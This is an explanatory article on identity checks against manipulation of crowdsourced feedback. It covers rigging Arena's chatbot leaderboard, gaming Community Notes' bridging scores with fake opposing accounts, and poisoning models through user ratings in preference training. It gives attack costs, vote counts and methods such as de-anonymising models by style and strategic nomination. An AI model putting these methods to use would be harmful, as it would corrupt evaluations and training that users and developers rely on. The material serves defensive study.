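# Anomaly-triggered verification for crowdsourced feedback used to train and steer AI

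## What public feedback decides in AI, and how suspicion-based checks work

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and platforms that use algorithms to decide what people see, collect many judgements from the public. People click thumbs up or thumbs down under a chatbot's answer, pick the better of two replies, or mark a fact-checking note as helpful. These votes, ratings and comments are called crowdsourced feedback when an operator uses them to rank an AI system, to train or correct it, or to select what it shows. The contributors are mostly strangers to the operator, and one person with fifty accounts can look like fifty people.

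Anomaly-triggered verification, also called adaptive friction, is one defence. The operator lets most accounts vote undisturbed and asks for an identity check only when an account's activity looks suspicious. This check can be any test of who or what is behind the account, from a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to tell people from software) to a request for a government document.

### Three systems that depend on public votes

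Arena is the best-known public leaderboard for chatbots. It began in 2023 as a research project at UC Berkeley, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), and has also been called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, two randomly chosen, unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Arena's *FAQ* explains that a statistical method called Bradley-Terry turns these votes into one score per model, much as chess ratings are calculated from games. In *$100M in eight months* (June 2026), Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported more than 82 million votes and over ten million visitors a month. A single model's rank can depend on far fewer votes, because the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* allows a new model to be listed once its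 rating settles and it has at least 1,000 votes.

LMArena told its users in 2025 that their votes had already changed how labs train models and which ones they release. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but it had also counted more than 300 tests of unreleased models on its site by April of that year, so labs were evidently paying attention. A developer gains if its own model climbs the leaderboard or a rival's drops. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, a paper by researchers at Google and four universities, showed in simulation that roughly a thousand dishonest votes could be enough to move a model up or down, because a simple classifier can usually identify which model wrote an answer from its wording. When the paper appeared in 2025, the site's operators knew of no real attempt at such manipulation.

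Community Notes, which the social network X pioneered, attaches corrections to misleading posts. Contributors write a note, often a sentence or two with a link to a source, and other contributors rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The ratings steer a ranking algorithm that determines whether the public sees the note. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta, TikTok and Google now run similar systems, and that Meta has dropped third-party fact-checking for its US users. Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI.

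Community Notes uses bridging-based scoring, which rewards agreement among raters who usually disagree, because under a simple majority vote the larger camp would win every dispute. The algorithm estimates each person's viewpoint from their past ratings, discounts the part of a note's support that those viewpoints explain, and shows the note only if enough support remains. Of the 1.85 million notes in the public data of January 2025, only 7.9% had the status of helpful. Anyone with a stake in a post has a motive to get a false correction shown or keep a true one hidden. Adding votes from one side does little under this scoring, but Selvam and colleagues found that a coordinated group can build up accounts that appear to disagree and then have them all agree on a chosen note.

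The ratings that train chatbots are the hardest of the three for outsiders to follow, because no public table shows their effect. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) reports that chatbot companies rely on ratings from ordinary users as well as paid annotators, and update their models on this feedback from time to time. These updates are a form of preference training, which adjusts a model to produce answers that people rated higher, either by reinforcement learning or by direct optimisation on the ratings. The change affects everyone who uses the model afterwards.

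In laboratory tests on small open models, Hillel and colleagues found that a simulated user, using only prompts and votes, could get a model to assert facts about an invented animal, repeat fake financial news and write insecure code. The experiments tested three assumptions that have led many in the field to consider this use of feedback low-risk: that other users' clicks would outweigh one user's, that the training affects tone more than knowledge, and that users can rate only what the model itself writes. Someone who wants a commercial chatbot to repeat a falsehood to strangers, or to put a security hole in their programs, has an obvious reason to try the same method.

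### One person with many accounts, and many people with one plan

A sybil account is one of several accounts that the same person or group secretly controls. A sybil attack is the use of many such accounts to gain influence as if they were separate people. The term dates from 2002, when Douceur concluded in *The Sybil Attack* that computers in a large peer-to-peer network, which has no central administrator, cannot in practice establish that two strangers on the network are separate parties.

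He considers the possible sources of evidence. A trusted agency could certify that each identity belongs to a different party. Without one, a computer must either test newcomers itself or accept those that existing members vouch for.

A direct test must require something that one party could not do on behalf of several, such as solving a separate computational puzzle for each identity within a time limit. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest member can solve ρ puzzles in that time and pass as ρ members. If the tests do not all happen at once, the attacker can pass as any number of members by solving the puzzles one after another. Vouching does not prevent this, because if q existing members are enough to admit a newcomer, an attacker with q identities can admit as many more as it likes. Preventing these attacks would require every party to have nearly equal resources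 and the whole network to run its tests simultaneously, which Douceur considered unrealistic at any large scale.

Unlike Douceur's network, a voting site has an owner who can act as the central authority, but the owner still can't tell which accounts belong to the same person. The tests an owner can easily run are resource tests of the kind Douceur analysed. A CAPTCHA, for example, takes only seconds, so one person can pass many in an afternoon. To do better, the site has to rely on an outside body that already tells people apart, such as a phone company or a passport office. Researchers turned to this kind of certification early. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that about half of the published papers either proposed certification or stated the problem without a solution. The survey also noted that somebody still has to make sure each party gets exactly one certificate.

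Brigading, in which many real people agree to vote together to change a result, can produce the same bulge in the vote count. If two thousand admirers of one company's chatbot agree in a group chat to vote for it, each would pass any identity check, even one that requires a passport, so no test of personhood can separate them from two thousand people who happened to like the same model. Community Notes therefore has components aimed at brigades that are separate from its core scoring, as Selvam and colleagues note.

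### A loop of four steps

Anomaly-triggered verification has four steps. First, the operator records when accounts vote, which devices and networks they use, how old they are, and how closely their choices match those of other accounts. Second, the operator uses these records to calculate a suspicion score and flags any account, or group of accounts, whose score passes a threshold. Third, the operator asks the flagged accounts for an identity check, while other users notice nothing. Fourth, the operator acts on the result, for instance by counting the votes of an account that passes and setting aside those of an account that fails or never replies. The outcomes also show which warning signs were useful, which informs the next round of scoring.

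Forty week-old accounts that vote almost entirely on one model's matches, and nearly always in its favour, may belong to one marketing department. They could equally belong to a university class that received the same assignment. The score cannot distinguish the two cases, but it is used only to choose which accounts to check. The scheme's advantage over banning suspicious accounts outright is that a wrongly flagged student can keep the account by spending a minute on the check, provided the student is able to pass it and bothers to take it.

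Few published trials have tested the complete loop on AI feedback. The case for it comes largely from work on login security, fake-review detection and attacks on recommender systems. The idea took its present form in login security.

### What login security contributed

Banking had an early version of suspicion-based checks. In 2011 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), a body of US bank regulators, told banks to detect and respond to anomalies both when customers log in and when they move money. Its *Supplement to Authentication in an Internet Banking Environment* compared this with the way the credit-card industry blocks fraudulent payments. The regulators judged that such monitoring could have prevented many of the frauds they had reviewed, because the transfers clearly did not fit the customers' habits.

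The equivalent for websites is risk-based authentication. After a user enters the correct password, the site compares the circumstances with earlier logins and, if the device or location is unusual, asks for more proof, such as a code from an email. In *Is This Really You?*, Wiefling, Lo Iacono and Dürmuth (2020) tested eight large services with accounts they had spent weeks making look ordinary. A change of network address alone made Google, Amazon, LinkedIn and the games shop GOG.com ask for more proof, but not Facebook, Steam, Twitch or iCloud. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the current US government standard, include the technique as an option.

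The first public evaluation of such a system used login records from LinkedIn. In 2016 Freeman, Jain and colleagues, in *Who Are You?*, showed how to score a login by comparing the user's own past with everybody's. Leaving out terms for the reputation of an address and for how likely a given user is to be a target, the core of the score is a product over the features of the login:

score = ∏ₖ p(xₖ) / p(xₖ | user)

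Here p(xₖ) is the share of all logins that have the value xₖ, such a certain browser, and p(xₖ | user) is the share of this user's own logins that have it. Suppose 20% of all logins come from that browser but 80% of this user's do. The browser contributes a factor of 0.25, which makes the login less suspicious. If the login also comes from a country that accounts for 5% of all logins but only 0.1% of this user's, the country contributes a factor of 50, and the product is 12.5. The site can set two thresholds, accepting logins that score below the lower one, refusing those that score above the higher one, and asking for more information in between. When the score used only the network address and browser details, the most suspicious 10% of logins included 89% of the known account takeovers.

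A larger study followed at the telecommunications company Telenor, covering 3.3 million users and 31.3 million login attempts. *Pump Up Password Security!* (Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2022) found that users rarely had to give further proof of identity, even when the system blocked more than 99% of attacks that used the victim's password and imitated part of their usual login context.

These are good results, but the detection rates do not carry over to votes, because a login check tests whether the user owns the account, while a feedback check has to test whether each account belongs to a separate person. Someone who controls forty sybil accounts is the rightful owner of all forty and can receive a code sent to any of their email addresses. The LinkedIn formula would not flag them either, since an account that always votes from the same laptop matches its own history. A feedback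 check therefore has to compare accounts with one another. Its operators also have poorer evidence about its mistakes, because victims of hijacked accounts tend to complain, whereas nobody reports being a duplicate. The login studies do support the general claim that a selective check can be rare and still useful.

### Checking everybody, or nobody

A selective check is a middle option between two simpler policies, always checking and never checking. Wiefling and colleagues explain that, for logins, a threshold set too low requests extra verification every time, while one set too high never requests it and so stops no attacks.

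Checking everyone avoids relying on a detector. TTS Arena, a leaderboard for synthetic speech, uses a mild version of this approach. Its rules, set out in *Voting*, require every voter to sign in with an account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that is at least 30 days old, so that each vote counts once. This limits votes per account but does not establish that each account belongs to a different person. A check that did so would require far more from people.

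Extra checks drive some contributors away. Freeman and colleagues ruled out challenging every login because a large percentage of legitimate users would be unwilling or unable to comply. Few people take the extra step when it is voluntary. Wiefling and colleagues cite figures of 2.5% of Twitter users and about 4% of Facebook users for two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof besides the password. People seem to mind less when the request is occasional. The 65 participants in a study by Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono, in *Verify It’s You*, found risk-based authentication more usable than its two-factor equivalents. Voters on a leaderboard are probably less patient than any of these groups, because they are doing the site a favour, while someone logging in wants to reach their own messages or money. Voters who stay may also have different tastes from those who leave, which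 would bias the ranking the check was meant to protect.

A platform that checks nobody keeps every willing contributor and demands no personal data, but it counts each sybil account as a person. Arena's operators already had some safeguards by the time of the 2025 manipulation study, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. These included bot protection, limits on the rate of voting and some detection of malicious users, and the paper describes logins and a CAPTCHA service as upcoming additions.

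How well the middle course works depends heavily on the false positive rate, which is the share of honest accounts that the detector wrongly flags, and the base rate, which is the share of all accounts that are sybil accounts. Even a low false positive rate can flag more honest accounts than sybil accounts, because there are usually many more honest ones. If one account in a thousand is a sybil account and the detector wrongly flags one honest account in a hundred, then about ten honest accounts face a check for every sybil account that does, even if the detector catches every sybil account.

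## Estimating what it takes to rig a model leaderboard

Knowing how much activity an attack needs helps an operator decide what counts as suspicious. Researchers have estimated this for chatbot leaderboards by adding simulated dishonest votes to real voting records. Their estimates depend on how the site turns votes into scores.

### How votes become a ranking

The Bradley-Terry method gives every model a strength, written ξ, and assumes that the strengths of two models determine how often one beats the other:

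P(A beats B) = exp(ξ_A) / (exp(ξ_A) + exp(ξ_B))

Suppose a leaderboard has only two models, A and B, and A has won 600 of their 1,000 battles. The best-fitting strengths give A a 60% chance of winning, so ξ_A exceeds ξ_B by ln(600/400), or about 0.41. Arena rescales its scores as in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so A would lead by about 70 points. An attacker who adds 100 votes for B cuts the lead to 32 points, and the 201st added vote puts B in first place. An attacker who changes existing votes instead needs about half as many, because each change takes a win from A and gives one to B. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) gives the general rule for a pair of models: a lead of Δ votes survives Δ − 1 forged votes, or ⌈Δ/2⌉ − 1 changed ones, where the brackets mean rounding up.

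A's only protection is its margin of 200 votes. If A had won 50,100 of 100,000 battles against the other model, the same 201 votes would still be enough. Margins near the top of real leaderboards are often small. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) tested this by deleting votes from existing records, and found the rankings fragile on Chatbot Arena and on platforms for vision, web design and search. According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, removing less than 0.3% of the ratings changed the top model on most platforms.

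With more than two models, the software calculates all the strengths together so that the predicted chances fit the whole record as closely as possible. A model's rank can therefore change because of battles it wasn't in. If B starts losing to a third model, C, B's strength falls and A may pass it.

### Why hiding the names gives little protection

Arena hides the models' names to stop people from voting for a favourite, but the voter writes the prompt, and each model has its own habits of vocabulary, length and layout. Arena shows the names after every vote, so regular visitors gradually learn which style belongs to which company.

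*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, a 2025 paper by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, measured how well a simple program could identify which model wrote an answer. The researchers gave the same prompts to 22 models, collected 50 answers per model for each prompt, and trained a classifier to distinguish one target model from the rest by counting words. With well-chosen prompts, it was right more than 95% of the time for most targets, where guessing would score 50%. A classifier that used only the length of an answer was right about 70% of the time. Huang and colleagues point out that a developer promoting its own model has an easier task because it can keep records of what the model has written.

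Later studies achieved lower but still useful accuracy under harder conditions. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, trained a classifier to tell 25 models apart and tested it on answers from the real site. It correctly identified each of the three models they tested in 22 to 30 of 30 cases. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, used battles from a public record, so they could not control the prompts. Their method exceeded 80% precision for models with downloadable weights and reached roughly 40–50% for models available only through a company's servers.

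### Few votes, many battles

Huang and colleagues estimated how many votes an attacker would need, using a log of 1.67 million Chatbot Arena votes from about 477,000 users. Their simulated attacker recognised the target model 95% of the time, voted for or against it whenever it seemed to appear, and otherwise abstained. They recalculated the ranking after every 1,000 battles.

There are eight ways to move a model by one place within the top five, and six of them took fewer than 1,000 votes. The easiest took 163. The hardest, moving the third-placed model down to fourth, took 3,125, probably because that model already had more than 77,000 votes, far more than its neighbours. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127. Models at the bottom of the table had fewer votes and were easier to move. For example, the model in 129th place climbed four places with 381 votes.

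However, the attacker had to submit far more prompts than votes. Huang and colleagues count every prompt submitted to the site as an interaction, whether or not a vote follows. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took about 206,000 interactions, or 66 for each vote. This is roughly the ratio expected by chance, since a site that picks two models at random from 129 will show any particular one about once in 65 battles.

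That gap is useful to a defender. The 3,127 votes would make up less than 0.2% of the log, but the 206,000 battles equal about an eighth of its votes. An account that starts 66 battles for every vote also doesn't behave like someone who came to compare chatbots. Min and colleagues simulated a rule that suspended users after a long run of identical responses. It removed about 80% of the gain from this kind of attack, even when it allowed 100 in a row. Fleisig and colleagues recommend that sites stop people from viewing many comparisons without voting.

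The gap is smaller for a model that the site shows more often. The April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allowed increased sampling of new and leading models. A new model also has few votes, so an attack is probably easiest in the weeks after a launch.

### Putting a price on the attack

Huang and colleagues turn these counts into money with a formula:

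total cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × account cost + N × action cost + detector cost

N is the number of actions the attack needs, and m is the number that one account can perform before the site stops it, so the first term is the total cost of the accounts. The action cost covers any charge per battle or vote, such as a fee for solving a CAPTCHA. The detector cost is the one-off cost of training the classifier that recognises the target. The researchers estimate it at no more than $440, based on collecting the models' answers to 200 prompts at $2.20 per prompt. On a site with no defences, one account would be enough, and the $440 would be nearly the entire cost of the attack.

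If each account costs $1 and can make at most 100 interactions, and actions are free, the attack that needed 206,000 interactions would require 2,060 accounts. The total would be $2,060 + $440 = $2,500. The interaction limit and account price are illustrative, not measured, so it is worth trying other values for both.

| Interactions allowed per account | Accounts needed | Total at $0.10 per account | Total at $1 | Total at $10 |
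|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 206 | $461 | $646 | $2,500 |
| 100 | 2,060 | $646 | $2,500 | $21,040 |
| 10 | 20,600 | $2,500 | $21,040 | $206,440 |

Making the limit ten times stricter raises the attacker's cost exactly as much as making accounts ten times more expensive, but the two affect honest users differently. A limit of ten interactions would stop an enthusiast on the first evening. Requiring an email address or phone number makes extra accounts expensive for an attacker but burdens few honest users, since most people already have one. Huang and colleagues suggest basing the limit on ordinary use, for example by setting it at the median number of queries. The average user in their log had cast only 3.5 votes, so most visitors might not notice a fairly low limit, though it might irritate the most active.

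The limit in the formula is per account over the whole attack, so it is easy to overestimate how much a daily limit helps. If the site allows 100 interactions per account per day and the attacker can wait 30 days, each account can make 3,000 interactions. The attack then needs 69 accounts and costs $509. A daily limit protects mainly against an attacker in a hurry, unless the operator also keeps a running total for each account.

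Charging for actions is a weaker defense than it may seem. If a solving service charged a fifth of a cent per CAPTCHA, requiring one at every battle would add $412 over 206,000 actions. Huang and colleagues thought a rule that rejects or discounts repeated prompts was more promising, because their attacker would have to train a new classifier each time. At $2.20 per action, that would cost about $453,000. This estimate looks too high, because the classifier built by Min and colleagues still worked on prompts it had not seen in training.

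In the formula, an identity check adds to the cost of an account. Suppose that accounts cost $1, that passing a check costs the attacker another $5, and that the site's detector flags half of the attacker's 2,060 accounts. The average account then costs $3.50, and the attack costs $7,650. Checking everybody would raise the total to $12,800 but would inconvenience every honest voter. A detector can also lower m. If accounts tend to be flagged after 50 interactions, an attacker who wants to avoid checks must buy 4,120 accounts, even if the site has no formal limit. The estimate depends heavily on the market price of verified accounts, which varies with the kind of check.

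### Using the other battles, the prompts and the list of models

The attacker in these calculations wastes more than 98% of the battles. Min and colleagues showed that an attacker can use those battles too, because under Bradley-Terry scoring a vote between two other models can also help the target. Their attacker tries to identify both models in every battle and casts the vote that most improves the target's position.

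In a simulation on about 1.7 million votes and 129 models, 20,000 manipulated battles raised the target model by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker acted only on battles that included the target. The target still gained five or six places when it never appeared in the attacker's battles. Adding 100,000 votes from other users reduced the gain by about one place at most. Min and colleagues also report that hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a rank, but most of their comparisons used 20,000. A more realistic test used 25 models, about 23,000 English-language votes and a classifier that sometimes misidentified the models. The average gain there was five places for an attacker with the full voting history and three for one with only the public scores.

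This removes much of the defender's advantage from the last calculation, since an attacker who votes in every battle no longer stands out by abstaining. The researchers also tried filtering individual votes, but when they discarded every vote in which a model lost despite a more than 70% chance of winning, the attacker still gained six or seven places. Such a filter also discards honest votes when the weaker model gives the better answer.

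In November 2026, Fleisig and colleagues extended the analysis to attacks that need no dishonest votes. They started from an earlier result that Bradley-Terry scoring implicitly follows the Borda count, an election rule that gives a candidate points for every rival ranked below it. Political scientists have long known that voters can exploit this rule by ranking a strong rival low, and parties by nominating extra candidates. Fleisig and colleagues tested equivalent attacks on a public set of just over 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models, allowing the attacker up to 10,000 additional votes or prompts.

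Strategic voting, which resembles the method of Min and colleagues, raised models by up to 20 places. Twenty-three of the 55 models rose by more than ten places. For many models, a gain of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes.

In the second method, strategic prompting, the attacker writes prompts in a subject or language in which the target model does unusually well, then votes for whichever answer is really better. This raised models by up to 15 places, as when Reka Core went from 33rd to 18th after extra battles in Hungarian. As few as 500 such prompts changed some ranks. The attacker does not need to know which models are answering, and every vote is sincere, so a search for dishonest votes would find none. The operator would have to notice the unusual run of prompts or, as Fleisig and colleagues propose, give each type of prompt a fixed weight in the score.

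Strategic nomination manipulates rankings by adding models to the leaderboard. Suppose A and B are tied, but A beats model C in 90% of battles and B beats it in only 60%. Each near-copy of C added to the leaderboard brings more battles that A wins more often than B does, so A moves ahead even though neither model has changed. Adding ten copies raised models by up to 15 places, though gains of one to seven were typical. Combined with strategic prompting, the method raised one model by 45 places. Checking voters' identities would not prevent this attack, because attackers carry it out by submitting models. Changing the scoring to give more weight to wins by strong models reduced the largest gain from nomination from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly.

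The researchers simulated all of these attacks on copies of voting data, and none tried to change a rank on the live site. The data are also small or old by current standards. Arena's text leaderboard now has more than five million votes, and Fleisig and colleagues found that the effort needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes. At that rate, the 2,000 votes that gained a model two or three places in their data would become about 100,000. If the same proportion held for the attack by Huang and colleagues, moving the fifth-placed model to first would take some 9,400 votes and 617,000 interactions, and the $2,500 in the example would become about $6,600. These extrapolations are rough because the effort needed also depends heavily on how close the leading models are at the time. Arena's code and search leaderboards are closer in size to the data that Fleisig and colleagues used,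 so their original figures may fit those better.

Two further differences make the simulated attacks look easier than real ones. The estimates leave out most of the site's defences. Min and colleagues also counted a model as rising in rank as soon as its score passed that of the model above it. Arena's published ranks, however, allow for ties when the uncertainty ranges of two scores overlap, and a change of method in July 2025 widened those ranges, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. A small rise in score may therefore not change the published rank.

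### Arena's rules in 2026

Arena's operators still invite visitors, in the site's FAQ, to submit as many prompts and votes as they like, though they count only votes cast while the models' names are hidden. A help page updated in March 2026 describes limits on how often a person can use each model and the chat as a whole, partly to prevent automated use, but gives no figures. Neither the FAQ nor the latest policy mentions the logins and CAPTCHA service that the operators were adding in early 2025, so outsiders cannot determine m or the account cost for the current site.

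More is public about how Arena filters votes after people cast them. Since July 2025 it has capped the number of votes it keeps on the most frequently repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. A second filter uses a language model to find conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its identity, and discards the votes from them, which make up less than 4% of the total. In September 2025 Arena began removing the votes of users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. In January 2026 it started applying its filters more consistently, which had minimal effect on the rankings.

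Of Arena's defenses, the filter for anomalous users is the closest to anomaly-triggered verification. Its stated purpose is to remove people who vote arbitrarily, regardless of answer quality. Someone trying to rig the ranking would vote very consistently, and Arena has not published how well the filter catches such voters. Huang and colleagues designed a statistical test to detect them, but the test has its own weaknesses. Arena's published rules describe deleting votes but not asking a suspicious voter for an identity check, so a person whose votes the filter removes by mistake has no evident way to get them back.

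There seems to be no confirmed case of fake votes changing a rank on Arena, and its changelog, which runs to late October 2026, records none. The best-documented case of gaming involved a developer, Meta, which entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in April 2025. According to a statement from LMArena quoted by Willison (2025), Meta had customised this version to appeal to human voters and had not made that clear enough. The site published more than 2,000 of the battles, added the publicly released version of the model and changed its policies. Checks on voters would not have helped, because the complaint concerned the model.

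The absence of a confirmed case is weak evidence that nobody has tried, since a successful attack would look like ordinary voting. People outside AI companies now also have a motive to rig a leaderboard. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, from a security vendor with an interest in the subject, describes a bet on Polymarket, a betting site, over which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026. The bet pays out according to Arena's text leaderboard at noon, New York time, on 31 December, so a gambler would need to hold a false rank only until then. Something similar may have happened in June 2026, when Spotify removed more than 500,000 artificial streams of a song after Kalshi, another betting site, had paid out on the song reaching number one, although nobody has shown that bettors were responsible. When an attack has a deadline, votes have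 to be checked before they count, because a filter that runs a few days later would correct the leaderboard after the gambler had collected the money.

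## Estimating what it takes to manipulate Community Notes

Rigging a leaderboard mainly takes enough votes, but rigging Community Notes also takes accounts that appear to disagree with one another, because bridging-based scoring discounts support that comes from only one side. X publishes the scoring code and, after 48 hours, the ratings, so researchers can use real data to estimate how many accounts an attack would take.

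### How the score works

The software counts a rating of helpful as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. It then predicts every rating with this formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is a baseline shared by all ratings. The rater intercept, i_u, measures how generous the rater is, and the note intercept, i_n, measures how well the note does with raters in general. The last term accounts for viewpoint. The rater factor, f_u, and the note factor, f_n, place the rater and the note on the same scale, which on X typically corresponds to political orientation. If the two factors have the same sign, their product is positive, which raises the predicted rating.

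Meta's *Community Notes* gives an example of inferring viewpoints from past ratings, in which three people watch the same sports videos. Alex and Harshita rate the same five football notes helpful, and Maria rates all five not helpful, so Maria probably sees football differently. If all three later rate a new note helpful, that is better evidence for the note than agreement between Alex and Harshita alone.

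The software adjusts all these numbers until the predictions fit the whole record as closely as possible, with a penalty for large values. A note can appear in public once its intercept passes about 0.40. The note's factor must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

A small example shows why one-sided support is not enough. Suppose the baseline and every rater's intercept are both 0.17, the values Selvam and colleagues use. Before accounting for the note, the formula predicts a rating of 0.34. A helpful rating is 0.66 above that, and a not-helpful rating is 0.34 below it. Two notes each receive 100 ratings, 90 of them helpful, from raters whose factors are either +0.5 or −0.5.

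| | Helpful ratings from raters at +0.5 | Helpful ratings from raters at −0.5 | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Note B | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 0 | 0.56 |

Note A's ratings average 0.66 above the prediction on one side and 0.34 below it on the other. Its intercept is the midpoint, (0.66 − 0.34) / 2 = 0.16, so it stays hidden. Note B's ratings average 0.56 above the prediction on both sides, so its intercept is 0.56 and it appears. Another 900 helpful ratings from the +0.5 side would hardly change Note A's intercept, because they would not change the average on either side. The table leaves out the penalties, but including them would give intercepts of about 0.19 and 0.51, which would still hide Note A and show Note B.

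If nobody on the other side rates the note, the software attributes most of the support to viewpoint, because it penalizes the intercept five times as heavily as the factor. A note whose only ratings were 100 helpful ones from people at +0.5 would have an intercept of about 0.28. More ratings from people at +0.5, however many, could not raise it above 0.30.

### Manufacturing agreement

An attacker can get around this by creating accounts that appear to hold opposing views. Selvam and colleagues simulated 100 accounts, each of which rated 100 existing notes as a person with an assigned viewpoint might. The attacker has to guess how the software will place each note, but a small model trained on the public data could do this reasonably well from the note's text alone. The accounts' factors were spread between −0.4 and 0.4, wide enough for the accounts to pass for people who usually disagree.

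The researchers then calculated how many extra ratings would lift each note past 0.40, using only notes less than two weeks old in the January 2025 data because older notes have a locked status. Each row of the table includes the notes in the rows above it.

| Notes with an intercept below | Share needing fewer than 10 ratings, using factors from −0.4 to 0.4 | Share using factors from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
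| −0.05 (the "not helpful" threshold) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (the "helpful" threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure of 10.7% assumes that the attacker can use factors as extreme as those of some real raters, which the simulated accounts did not reach. With the factors they did reach, the figure is 7.0%. The exact position of each account matters little, however. Moving each account by up to 0.15 from its ideal position meant that the attack needed at most one more rating in 99% of cases.

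Most of the vulnerable notes are already fairly close to the threshold, and none of the notes scoring below −0.05 could pass it with so few ratings. With that few, the attack can therefore promote a note that honest raters found mediocre, but not one that they clearly rejected. Selvam and colleagues also found that a handful of hostile ratings could push many helpful notes back below 0.40, although X sometimes requires a note to fall below 0.39 before it loses its helpful status.

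The analysis also found that, oddly, the formula can raise a note's score when someone rates it "not helpful". If the 100 helpful ratings in the earlier one-sided example come from raters at −0.5, the note's intercept is again about 0.28. One more rating from someone further out on the same side, at −1, raises the intercept to about 0.29 if the rating is "helpful", but to about 0.34 if it is "not helpful".

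This happens because the software had attributed most of the support to a shared viewpoint. If that were right, somebody at −1 should like the note even more than the people at −0.5 do. When that person dislikes it, viewpoint becomes a worse explanation for the other 100 ratings, and the software attributes more of the support to the note itself. The effect occurs only when the existing raters are tightly clustered on one side and the new rater is further out in the same direction. Selvam and colleagues call the property arguably undesirable. Because of it, checking for suspicious "helpful" ratings is not quite enough to detect manipulation, and the operator should also check how much each rating changed the score.

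### From $30.50 to thousands of dollars

Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost of changing one note's status with a formula much like the one for leaderboards:

total cost = c_m + n_v × n_a × c_a + n_v × c_v

The first term, c_m, is the cost of training the model that predicts how the software will place notes. It is close to zero, since processing the text of every note costs at most $20 and a free allowance covers it. The number of ratings needed is n_v, and n_a is the number of accounts needed to get one rating counted, which is normally one. The cost of an account, c_a, is about $3 a month, because contributors must verify a phone number from a trusted carrier and that is the price of a cheap US prepaid plan. Casting a rating, c_v, costs about five cents, based on ten seconds of work at California's minimum wage. For ten ratings, the total is:

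$0 + 10 × 1 × $3 + 10 × $0.05 = $30.50

Phone service makes up $30 of this. The total seems too low for a first attack because it leaves out building the accounts' histories. At five cents a rating, 100 earlier ratings would add $5 per account. Accounts must also be at least six months old before they can rate notes, and phone service for that whole time would cost $18 per account instead of $3. Together, these changes would bring the total to $230.50. The accounts can be reused, however, and if they changed the status of 20 notes, the cost would fall to $12 per note.

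These are all small sums for a political campaign or a company facing an embarrassing correction. Selvam and colleagues considered several ways to raise the cost. CAPTCHAs would make each rating more expensive, but they would also slow down honest raters, and a note's value depends on how quickly it appears. Requiring stricter phone checks or older accounts would shut out some legitimate contributors. A higher threshold would hold back good notes along with bad ones.

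The researchers discuss applying these measures to everyone, not just to suspicious accounts. Checking only suspicious accounts would avoid much of the harm, but by itself would add little to the cost of such a small attack. If X flagged five of the ten accounts and each check cost the attacker $5 to pass, the attack would cost only $25 more. Identity checks become a serious expense when the attacker needs hundreds of accounts, so they work best alongside a defence that raises the number of accounts needed.

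### The other safeguards on X

The $30.50 estimate covers only the core formula. X runs further tests before it shows a note, and Selvam and colleagues describe how three of them would affect this attack.

Correlated-rater detection looks for accounts that rate the same notes in unusually similar ways. X may discard their ratings, or recalculate the scores without them and look for notes whose intercepts change a lot. This safeguard fits the attack best because a group leaves a clearer pattern with each note its members rate together. It therefore limits the savings from reusing accounts, though there is probably little evidence to detect the group the first time its accounts act together.

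Another test recalculates each note's intercept without the most active 0.1% of raters. If the result is too low, the note needs more ratings. This also works mainly against repeated attacks, in which a few accounts become very active. X also requires at least four, and sometimes more, helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale. This requirement stops a simple one-sided campaign but adds at most a few ratings to an attack whose accounts are already on both sides.

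These tests left a gap, so the researchers worked with X to add another, which they call population sample filtering. Contributors rate some notes because they come across them or go looking for them, and others because X asks them to, through a notification or a feed labelled "Needs Your Help". X now calculates a second score from the ratings it asked for, and withholds a note if the two scores differ too much. Attackers who target a note cannot choose which accounts X will ask to rate it.

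Selvam and colleagues do not give the rate at which X samples contributors, so suppose it asks a random 1% of them about each note. An attacker would then need about 1,000 accounts to expect ten in the sample. In the formula, n_a rises from 1 to 100 and the cost from $30.50 to $3,000.50, or to about $23,000 with six months of phone service and the earlier ratings included. Because the draw is random, 1,000 accounts would still get fewer than ten places in the sample almost half the time. For a 95% chance of at least ten, the attacker would need roughly 1,600 accounts.

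Selective identity checks would be more useful at this scale. If X flagged half of the 1,000 accounts and each check cost $5 to pass, the checks would add $2,500 to the cost of manipulation. A group of 1,000 accounts would also give a detector far more activity to compare. But none of the safeguards in the paper involves requesting proof of identity from a suspicious rater. X checks phone numbers when people sign up, and later responds to suspicious patterns by discarding ratings or withholding notes.

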